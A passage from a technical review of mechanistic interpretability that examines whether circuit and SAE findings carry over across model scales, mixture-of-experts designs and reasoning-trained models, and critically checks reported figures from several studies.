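Llama treats each number up to 999 as one token. Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits and must combine them in a further step, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate groups of MLP neurons for units, tens and hundreds across models that split numbers differently. Its example, 347 + 231, involves no carrying. In 36 + 59, the neurons for the tens digit would also need information about whether the units add up to more than 9, so the groups could not work entirely independently.

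### A reported overlap of 82%

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) appears to directly measure how similar circuits remain as models get larger. It reports that the circuits of Llama 7B and Llama 70B overlap by 0.82 on modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after dividing a sum by 113), 0.74 on factual questions and 0.67 on identifying what a pronoun refers to. Between GPT-2 and Llama, the overlaps on the same tasks are 0.68, 0.49 and 0.38.

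Overlap is again the share of all edges that appear in both circuits. The edges connect features learned from each model's activations, and the researchers match features across models by how closely their activations correlate. They don't give a threshold for a match, a random baseline or the variation between repeated runs. Matching could therefore produce high overlap by chance, as it can with SAE features. The circuits also leave out attention heads, and the code is available only on request.

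More seriously, several figures seem impossible. If each edge can match only one edge in the other model, the overlap cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger one. The table compares this limit with the reported overlap. Uddin and colleagues don't say which GPT-2 model they compared with which Llama model. The last row therefore uses the larger of the two GPT-2 circuits they list for this task and the smaller Llama circuit, which gives the highest limit.

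| Models | Task | Edges | Highest possible overlap | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and 70B | Modular arithmetic | 3,412 and 8,923 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Llama 7B and 70B | Factual questions | 4,891 and 9,234 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 medium and Llama 7B | Modular arithmetic | 623 and 3,412 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The researchers may have let several edges match the same edge, or compared circuits other than those in their tables, but they don't mention doing either. They also report that a brute-force search for a circuit in GPT-2 small took four hours. The search cannot have tried every combination of features, because their feature dictionary for that model has 6,144 entries and even 100 features have about 10³⁰ possible subsets.

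The researchers report more overlap within a family than between families. This pattern is plausible, but their figures are not usable evidence for it unless they publish the code and explain the discrepancies. The arithmetic experiments by Nikankin and colleagues are much better evidence for the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters, although they compare kinds of neuron rather than edges.

### Large models and difficult tasks

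When a finding from one model does not appear in another of a different size, researchers need to know whether the second model can do the task. If it can't, as with the smaller Chinchillas, there may be no working circuit to find, and the failed search is not evidence against the method. The same applies to Pythia-70M, which never learned the name task.

Models of similar size can differ widely in ability. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sums of numbers with up to six digits. Llama 3 8B answered 97% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 61%. The study then analysed Llama because it was the most accurate. This is a sensible way to find a working mechanism, but it leaves open whether Qwen2.5 has a less reliable version of the same mechanism or a different one.

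A model's measured accuracy also depends on the prompts. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the additions that Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it, but only 23% of those that Nikankin and colleagues used. The second set had numbers up to 300 instead of 99, and its prompts gave the problem without instructions. A researcher who tried only the second set could underestimate what GPT-J can do.

If a model does the task well but the analysis fails, the model's size may be the obstacle. Much of the difficulty is the amount of computation required. GPT-J has more than 440,000 MLP neurons in the layers that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined, too many to patch one at a time, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. There are usually even more SAE features than neurons. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* identifies the number of features as an obstacle for existing circuit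 searches and uses sparse regression to find connections between features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reduces the computation by placing SAEs only at intervals between layers.

These shortcuts make it possible to study larger models but give up some detail. Gradients only approximate the effect of an intervention, and SAEs at intervals don't show the steps between them. Training the SAEs has been easier to scale. Anthropic tuned its method in smaller experiments before extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Interpreting the results of a search is harder to speed up, and Lieberum and colleagues describe identifying and classifying components by hand as very labour-intensive.

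### Models with many MLPs in each layer

Some large models also have a different structure. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer computes

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*), over the *k* experts with the highest router scores

where *h* is the token's activation, *E*ᵢ(*h*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. If a layer has 64 experts and *k* is 2, each token uses only 2 of the 64. Developers can therefore give a model many more parameters without a matching increase in the computation for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the models on Neuronpedia, has this design.

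The studies of induction heads, the name circuit and factual recall used models without experts, so whether their findings hold in mixture-of-experts models is mostly an open question. Findings about attention heads seem more likely to carry over than findings about MLPs, because the design changes only the MLPs. Suppose a researcher uses ROME to edit the location of the Space Needle in one expert. The edit can take effect only when the router sends the relevant token to that expert, so the model might give the new location in one sentence and the old one in another.

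Research on mixture-of-experts models has begun with the experts. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses SAEs and concludes that experts have narrow specialities that people can interpret. This suggests that SAEs work on these models too, but not that the features found in other models also appear in them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) interprets models at the level of whole experts, which would leave far fewer units to examine than there are neurons or SAE features.

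Other researchers change a model's design to make the model easier to interpret, as in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) and *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026). Success in interpreting these models is weaker evidence that models built for other purposes can be interpreted.

Circuit methods also need changes for mixtures of experts. If a researcher patches an activation before the router, the router may choose different experts. The output could then change because the patched activation carries different information, because different weights now process it, or both. Running the experiment twice, once letting the router choose again and once holding its original choices fixed, would help separate these effects. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar simplification when they hold Haiku's attention patterns fixed. In both cases, the resulting circuit doesn't explain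 what the researcher held fixed.

Ablation is also ambiguous, because a researcher can either set an expert's output to zero after the router has chosen it or exclude the expert beforehand so that another takes its place. Excluding it may do less damage, even if the expert normally matters. A fair control would remove other experts that process about as many tokens, since removing a rarely used expert will usually do little harm.

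An SAE trained on a layer's combined output can use every token, but an SAE trained on a single expert can use only the tokens routed to that expert. With 64 equally used experts and two per token, 500 million tokens of text would supply about 16 million for each expert. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that so little data can change which features an SAE learns. Researchers who compare experts would therefore need either much more text or a measure of how much the features vary between training runs.

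## Models trained to reason at length

Most of the models in the earlier sections start answering with the first token they write. Nearly all leading models can now write a long passage of reasoning first, because developers train them further to do so. This training changes a model's weights but usually not its architecture, so a researcher can look for the same heads, MLPs and features as before, though their functions may have changed.

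### Two ways to make a reasoning model

Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or from a version that already follows instructions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Alibaba used this method to train QwQ-32B. DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning with training on written examples to make R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate text that a larger reasoning model wrote. DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Qwen and Llama with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

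Most interpretability studies of reasoning models use models distilled from R1, which need less hardware and have well-studied base models. But a distilled model learns from text that R1 has already written, so it may pick up R1's phrasing without the internal changes that made the phrasing useful in R1. Findings about distilled models therefore need checking in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

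The most visible change is that the models write longer responses. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation writes about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 13,000 on the harder AIME25. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides R1's reasoning into defining the problem, working out a first answer, and reconsidering that answer any number of times. Much of the interpretability work is about backtracking, in which the model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

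Only some of the differences in behaviour between reasoning-trained and instruction-following models persist as models get larger. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the two kinds of model at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The gap persisted across this range for the three behaviours that reasoning training amplified most. For the behaviours that training left largely unchanged, the gap narrowed with size, and at 32 billion parameters the instruction-following models matched or exceeded the reasoning-trained ones.

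### Thousands of predictions in place of one

Most circuits in this report explain a single prediction, such as "Mary" after "gave a drink to". A reasoning model's answer depends on thousands of predictions that the model makes in sequence and then reads back. If *x* is the problem, *r* the reasoning and *y* the answer, then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *r*), summed over all possible *r*

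where P(*r* | *x*) is itself a product of next-token probabilities. A circuit for the answer token explains only the last factor, for one piece of reasoning, and that factor can be almost trivial. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 95", the model only has to copy the number. A circuit of copying heads would be perfectly faithful and leave out how the model got 95.

Ablations become harder to interpret too. Suppose a researcher disables some heads that help add 36 and 59. The model might write 94, check the sum another way a few lines later, and correct it. Accuracy would not fall, even though the heads matter for addition. This resembles the self-repair described earlier, except that it happens in the text. An early intervention can also change everything the model writes afterwards, and sampling produces different reasoning each time, so researchers have to compare many runs.

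Older findings can still hold for individual predictions. For example, the distilled Qwen model that Choe and colleagues tested kept Qwen's pattern of factual recall.

### Steering a base model with a reasoning model

If a base model already has the abilities that long reasoning requires, it should improve when something else determines when it uses each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Their method has three steps:

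1. They averaged a reasoning-trained model's activations over each sentence it wrote and trained a very small SAE on the averages. The SAE's features served as categories of reasoning step.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning-trained model had written. They also trained one general "bias" vector on randomly chosen reasoning.
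3. The base model then solved new problems. The reasoning-trained model processed the text as it grew, the SAE identified the most active category, and the base model received the matching vector.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500. The last column is the share of the gap between the base and reasoning-trained models that steering closed.

| Base model | Reasoning-trained model | Base | Steered | Reasoning-trained | Gap closed |
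|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distillation | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distillation | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distillation | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distillation | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The QwQ result is the best evidence for this, since steering about 12% of tokens closed most of the gap. The Llama result is close to a failure. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, steering closed 56% of Llama's gap, but the larger Qwen models had so little room to improve that the 82% recovery for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model was a gain of 1.8 percentage points.

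A revised version of the paper covers nine pairs of models and finds a sharper contrast. Steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. One possible reason is that a distilled model can learn abilities from its teacher that its base model lacked, whereas reinforcement learning builds on the model's own attempts. However, all the models trained by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5, so the result may not hold for other families.

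The controls suggest that timing accounts for less of the gain than the paper's title implies. With QwQ-32B, the bias vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the total improvement. Adding category vectors chosen at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Choosing the right category at the right moment therefore added 6.6 points, or about 33 of the 500 problems. Venhoff and colleagues found that the bias vector captures general features of style and structure, such as fuller explanations.

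The reasoning-trained model controlled the timing and also affected the choice of tokens. The researchers tried each vector at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning-trained model gave the highest probability. They argue correctly that 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, but repeated choices between tokens could pass on much more information than the vectors do. Fixing the strength in advance would show how much these choices contributed.

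### A backtracking direction in base Llama

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one behaviour in one pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and its R1 distillation. The distilled model wrote reasoning for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on this text and computed a steering vector from each:

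*v* = (average activation before backtracking) − (average activation over all the sampled positions)

The activations came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. A vector taken there is more likely to capture what leads to backtracking than to capture the word "Wait" itself.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack about as much as adding the distilled model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 and worked best around layer 10 of 32, well before the late layers where Usama and Chang found models diverging. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a direction already present in the base model.

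They compared the base model's backtracking vector with several alternatives, including the average activation and vectors from sentences that made deductions or set up the problem. It had a much larger effect than any of them, though random noise also produced some extra "Wait" tokens. The logit lens showed that the vector did not simply raise the scores of "wait" and "but". Vectors from later layers did raise those scores, but were less effective for steering.

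Ward and colleagues used a cruder measure of backtracking, counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". When they read the sentences this method picked out, about 83% did backtrack. Judged against GPT-4o's labels, however, the method's precision fell from 63% without steering to 48% at the highest steering strength they compared. Strong steering may therefore increase the use of these words more than it increases backtracking.

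The base model was also reading text that the distilled model had written. Its activations show that it represents something about a passage that is about to change course, which would help it predict ordinary text too, but they don't show that it has a procedure for backtracking in its own work. The direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and Ward and colleagues consider it only one component of the mechanism.

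The failure to make base Llama backtrack counts against the view that base models only need to learn when to use their abilities. Venhoff and colleagues used the same two models and trained their vectors directly on the desired text, yet closed only 3.5% of the gap on MATH500. Together, these results suggest that distillation connected a direction Llama already had to the behaviour that direction now triggers.

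### What changed in the MLPs

Hu and colleagues examined the changes in the weights more directly, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its R1 distillation. In each layer, they combined the base model's MLP with a small sparse network *T*, called a transcoder adapter, and trained *T* to supply the difference:

MLP_base(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ MLP_reasoning(*x*)

Attention and all other components came from the distilled model, so the features of *T* describe only what training changed in the MLPs. This makes them easier to study than the features of a whole model.

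With the adapters, the combined model reasoned at the same length as the distilled model and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gain in accuracy. Without them, it showed little sign of long reasoning, even though it had the distilled model's attention heads. The changes to the MLPs therefore seem necessary. The experiment is less informative about attention, because the distilled model's heads may not work properly with MLPs they were not trained with. Testing the new MLPs with the old attention heads would help show whether the changes to attention are also necessary.

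A language model labeled 7,000 of the adapter features. It classified 48% as general language features, 37% as concerning technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 8.6% as directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that training may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning-specific structure, but they treat the count as a rough measure. A few reasoning features could have a large effect, and a feature that responds to mathematics might still be part of a new way of solving problems.

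Researchers traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapters cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the distilled model also shortened its responses but slightly reduced accuracy. Much of this model's visible hesitation was apparently unnecessary for getting the right answer, so the number of "wait" tokens is not a reliable measure of how well a model reasons.

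### Reusing a base model's SAE

Researchers could save a lot of work if SAEs trained on base models still worked after reasoning training. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, six of which are base versions.

There seems to be no thorough published test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a model before reasoning training still work on it afterward. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of further training, and it varies by model family. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs for base versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen 1.5 model reconstructed the chat versions' activations surprisingly well, while those for the original Gemma 2B did not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise found that performance dropped significantly in Gemma 2B and much less in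 Mistral 7B. But it used a coding version of Gemma and a mathematics version of Mistral, so the kind of training may explain part of the difference.

Further training may be enough to fix an SAE that fails to transfer. In the chat study, the base Mistral SAE was trained on another 5 million chat activations and became competitive with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

An SAE could reconstruct activations well on average and still miss the features involved in backtracking during reasoning, because tokens such as "wait" are a small share of the text. A better test would run the base and reasoning-trained models on the same reasoning text and measure the SAE's errors separately near backtracking. High errors there in both models would suggest that the SAE had not seen enough text of this kind, while high errors only in the reasoning-trained model would suggest that that model's representations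 had changed.

### SAEs trained on reasoning models

Other researchers have trained SAEs directly on reasoning models. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains SAEs for the distilled Llama model. Some SAEs were trained on general text, some on R1's mathematical reasoning, and some on an equal mixture of the two. Comparing them could show how much the choice of text affects the features. Neuronpedia labels one feature from the reasoning-only version as mathematical expressions or calculations, but this feature could easily occur in a model without reasoning training too.

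The evidence on R1 is preliminary. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, and describes R1 as qualitatively different from models without reasoning training. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of Goodfire's post, steering failed from R1's first token and worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Researchers who steered from the first token, as is usual, could have wrongly concluded that R1 lacked the relevant features.

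In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning features in the distilled Llama model. They chose ten words associated with reasoning, mostly ones that R1 uses much more often than ordinary written solutions do. They then ranked 65,536 SAE features by how much more strongly each activated around these words than in the rest of the text. They judged that 46 of the top 200 represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

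Amplifying one of these features raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. This was the largest gain among the seven features reported. The largest gain on MATH500 was 2.2 percentage points. Most of the seven features also made the reasoning longer, but the one with the largest AIME gain made it slightly shorter.

Galichin and colleagues also report that the features are absent from the base model, which seems to conflict with the results of Ward and colleagues. Both could be right, because an SAE can miss features the model has, as Paulo and Belrose found.

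### Do these features respond to reasoning or to "wait"?

A feature that researchers find by looking around particular words may respond only to the words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They model an activation during reasoning as

*h* = *a* · *v*₁ + *b* · *g*

where *v*₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as "wait", and *g* is the varying content of the reasoning, spread evenly on average over *m* other directions. In this idealised case, the sparsity penalty *λ* shrinks every coordinate by *λ*/2 and sets the smallest ones to zero. The cue survives because it is concentrated in one coordinate. The expected share of the content's squared length that survives is at most

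√(2/π) · exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, with *u* = *λ*√*m* / (2*b*)

For *b* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, this limit is 48% when the content covers 16 directions and 1.4% when it covers 100. A cue of size 1 would keep 75% of its size in either case. Real SAEs learn their directions and may not behave this way, so the experiments matter more than this calculation.

Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning text from web text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into web text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, counting those with small effects. With the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, the figures were 77% and 59% on the two datasets.

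They then examined 248 of the remaining features. For each one, they had Gemini 3 Pro write non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

These results are a good reason not to label a feature "reasoning" just because it is active in reasoning text, but they are weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many ordinary features might fail the same test. Running the test on features whose meaning is undisputed would show how strict it is. Only one of the six models was trained for reasoning, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features.

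Their steering results do not support a firm conclusion either. They describe the effects as minimal changes or losses, but amplifying one feature reduced Gemma 3's accuracy on GPQA, a four-option science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so amplifying it probably disrupted the model's output as a whole.

One way to reduce the problem is to look at the activations *before* "wait" appears. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), Ward and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the distilled Llama model and its base model, then searched for features that affect the probability of "wait". Venhoff and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that features promoting the word and features suppressing it both influence the reasoning that follows. Such features do more than detect a word already in the text, but they could still control the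 style of the reasoning more than its content.

### Using sentences as steps

Patching every token in a long piece of reasoning would take too much computation, and single tokens rarely correspond to steps in an argument. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, therefore measures the importance of whole sentences, in three ways:

- **Resampling:** The model finishes the problem 100 times, after either the original sentence or one with a different meaning. If 80% of answers are correct after the original and 50% after the alternatives, for example, the sentence matters a great deal.
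- **Attention:** Some attention heads, called receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences. The researchers look for sentences that get unusually high attention from all later ones.
- **Suppression:** The researchers block attention to one sentence and measure how the model's predictions change in each later sentence.

All three methods found a few sentences with a disproportionate influence on the rest of the reasoning, typically those in which the model plans or backtracks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention method on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation and also found that many influential sentences involved planning or self-reflection. It did not remove the sentences to check whether they were important.

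*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises the suppression method because it measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens, not the effect on the sentence the model wrote. The method also removes only one sentence at a time. If the model states an intermediate result twice, removing either statement may have little effect even though the model needs one of them. The paper's method, AttriCoT, fits a causal model that can use several interventions together.

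Sentence-level methods are easier to apply across families than circuit searches because researchers don't have to match heads or features between models. Resampling doesn't require access to the weights, only a way to make the model continue a given text. These methods show which sentences matter, but researchers still need to look inside the model to find out how it uses them.

### Existing abilities or new mechanisms

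The success of steering with QwQ-32B supports the view that reasoning training mostly changes when a model uses its existing abilities. Evidence that very small changes to a model can produce most of the improvement also supports this view. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which adapters of rank one, the smallest possible kind, recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. *Resa* reports that a cheap tuning method based on SAEs retained more than 97% of the performance of models trained by reinforcement learning. However, a small change to the weights can create a new mechanism if it connects parts that previously worked separately.

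The base Llama model already had the direction that Ward and colleagues found, but adding it caused backtracking only in the distilled model. An earlier study of base Llama could have found the direction but not its later function. This suggests that findings about what a model represents are more likely to hold after reasoning training than findings about how those representations affect its behavior.

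For Qwen2.5 models, the evidence suggests more clearly that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the model already had. Qwen2.5 may be a special case, perhaps because its original training included more worked solutions than Llama's, leaving less for reinforcement learning to add. Repeating both steering experiments on a model from another family, before and after reinforcement learning, would test this. Studying snapshots saved during reinforcement learning would be even more informative. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, using SAEs to track how easy and difficult problems strengthen or suppress reasoning features. Such a test would need to control for how often the model writes words such as "wait", since a feature could grow stronger just because those words become more frequent.

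## Whether shared reference models help researchers compare results

Much of the early evidence on circuits came from GPT-2 small, and much of the evidence on reasoning training comes from Qwen2.5. When many researchers study the same model, they can check and extend each other's work. But they may also mistake detailed knowledge of one model for knowledge of language models in general.

### Checking a new tool against a known circuit

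Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a known circuit in GPT-2 small to test a newer tool, cross-layer transcoders. These are sparse networks that take the input to each layer's MLP and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic used them in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that outsiders cannot repeat.

Goodfire applied the transcoders to the year-comparison task. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that lower the scores of years before the war began and raise those of later years. Goodfire selected features using one prompt, in which the war began in 1711, then measured how each feature affected the possible answers for about 100 starting years.

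Some of the most influential features raised the scores of later years. But one favoured numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 1711, and others favoured even numbers or multiples of five. If the model had not been studied before, researchers might have accepted these features as a complete account of how it compares years.

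The mismatch was visible because the circuit was already known, but knowing the circuit did not show what caused it. Goodfire suggests that using a single prompt may have brought in irrelevant features, and that its method for measuring a feature's effect may not suit transcoders. The earlier account of the circuit could also be incomplete.

Published explanations sometimes need correcting, and public models make this possible. Tigges and colleagues classified head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of cases, so the label is probably too simple.

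Shared models also reduce the time and computing power that research takes. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined why GPT-2 small sometimes fails to choose the right name. They used a public SAE with 24,576 features, and the main analysis took about 20 minutes on a laptop. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the analysis with other prompts.

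### How methods rank on different models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the performance measure as well as the models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use it to compare circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

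where *m* is the difference in score between the correct answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves exactly like the full model has a faithfulness of 1.

Because faithfulness depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, they calculate it at several sizes and average the distance from 1:

distance = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*, from *k* = 0 to 1

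where *C*ₖ is a circuit containing a share *k* of the model's edges. The best possible distance is 0. The table shows the distances for some of the methods on the name task.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Estimating edge effects from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
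| Averaging gradients over several inputs between the corrupted and original prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Keeping edges between similar outputs and inputs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Choosing edges at random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The ranking of methods changes considerably with the model. Patching every edge was the best method on GPT-2 small but far worse than the gradient methods on Qwen. Averaging gradients made no difference on GPT-2 small but a large one on Qwen. The method based on similarity clearly beat random selection on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on Gemma and Llama. A researcher who tested only GPT-2 small would have reached the wrong conclusion about how all three techniques perform on these other models.

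Some of the change may come from how Mueller and colleagues ran the methods. Patching every edge is slow, so they used fewer examples for it and could not run it on the two larger models. Patching also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are missing.

A more stable result was that averaging gradients over several inputs performed best on average across models and tasks. This makes it a useful recommendation for someone with a new model, though another method may do better there. Rankings also depended on the task. By a second measure, which rewards only components that help performance, a method that scores individual neurons did best on simple multiple-choice questions in Llama. On easy science questions in the same model, it did no better than random selection.

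GPT-2 small was usable for only one of the benchmark's four tasks. When it had to choose among the four letters in the simple multiple-choice questions, it was right 30% of the time, close to chance. Keeping it as the main reference model would therefore limit which abilities researchers can study.

### Two accuracy figures for GPT-2 small

Researchers who use the same model can still measure different things. On the name task, Wang and colleagues report 99.3% for GPT-2 small, while Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7%. The table compares what each study counted as correct and includes two figures from the benchmark.

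| Study | Prompts | What counts as correct | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | The correct name scores higher than the repeated name | 99.3% |
| Mueller and colleagues, choosing between the two names | 1,000 | The correct name scores higher than the repeated name | 100% |
| Mueller and colleagues, free answer | The same 1,000 | The model writes the correct name | 92% |
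| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 | The first word the model writes is the correct name | 79.7% |

A model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still write something else, such as "the" or "her". Wang and colleagues found that the correct name had an average probability of only 49%. On the benchmark, switching from a choice between two names to a free answer lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. Both benchmark figures come from the same prompts, so the drop is due to the change in scoring.

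Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the phrase "the keys", one of the eight objects in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Without those 45 prompts, its accuracy would have been 92.5%, almost the same as the benchmark's 92%.

A plausible explanation is that "the keys to" often comes before "the", as in "the keys to the car". The audit would count "the" as a failure even if the model still ranked "Mary" above "John". The researchers have released the model's answers, so this would be easy to check.

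They describe 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. The scoring rule can even determine whether two models appear to differ. When any answer is allowed, GPT-2 small scores 92% on the benchmark's prompts and Llama 3.1 8B scores 71%, but both score 100% when answers are limited to the two names.

The audit also shows that an explanation can depend on the prompts. The SAE feature that best distinguished failures from successes responds to cryptographic keys, but removing it did not help. Accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of prompts from different random seeds, the model had difficulty with keys in all five, but this feature ranked first in only one.

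### Conclusions that fit one model

A shared model is still a single sample, however well researchers understand it. GPT-2 small's copy-suppression heads hurt its performance on the name task, while those in Pythia help. A researcher who studied only GPT-2 small could not tell which effect is more common.

Methods can also become adapted to the model researchers develop them on. If researchers try many versions and keep the one that works best on GPT-2 small, they may be selecting for that model's peculiarities. DoLa may be an example, since its developers based it on a pattern in Llama 1 and it did little for most later models. Mueller and colleagues warn of a similar problem with tasks, and deliberately included two that researchers had rarely or never studied in this way.

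Haklay and colleagues tested whether a set of heads shares a role by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Heads with the same role should be nearly interchangeable. This test does not rely on published explanations.

Groupings that scored well on this test also tended to match the published ones on the name task in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.03 for the same task in Pythia-160M and between 0.32 and 0.51 for the other three tasks. The test would have looked much more dependable if the researchers had tried it only on the best-known circuit. The low correlation in Pythia may be partly due to errors in the published grouping, which includes the doubtful previous-token head.

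### Random rewards that helped Qwen

A dispute in training research shows that results from a single model family can be misleading. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

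*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, including when wrong answers were rewarded. It attributes Qwen's gains to data contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. The paper notes that the prompt format probably made Qwen's starting accuracy look too low, so some of the apparent gain may come from adapting to the format.

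*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found large gains from incorrect rewards in Qwen3-8B as well, but not in Llama or OLMo 2. But contamination isn't the only possible explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards, combined with a limit on how far each update can change the model, mainly affect how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The model could then rely more on answers it already favours without learning anything from the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* also describes gains in some models outside the Qwen family and leaves the question open.

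Under any of these explanations, a researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could credit it with gains that random rewards would also have produced. The same caution applies to the steering results for models trained by reinforcement learning, because those models all started from Qwen2.5. Testing a second model family would help, as would adding a control with random rewards.

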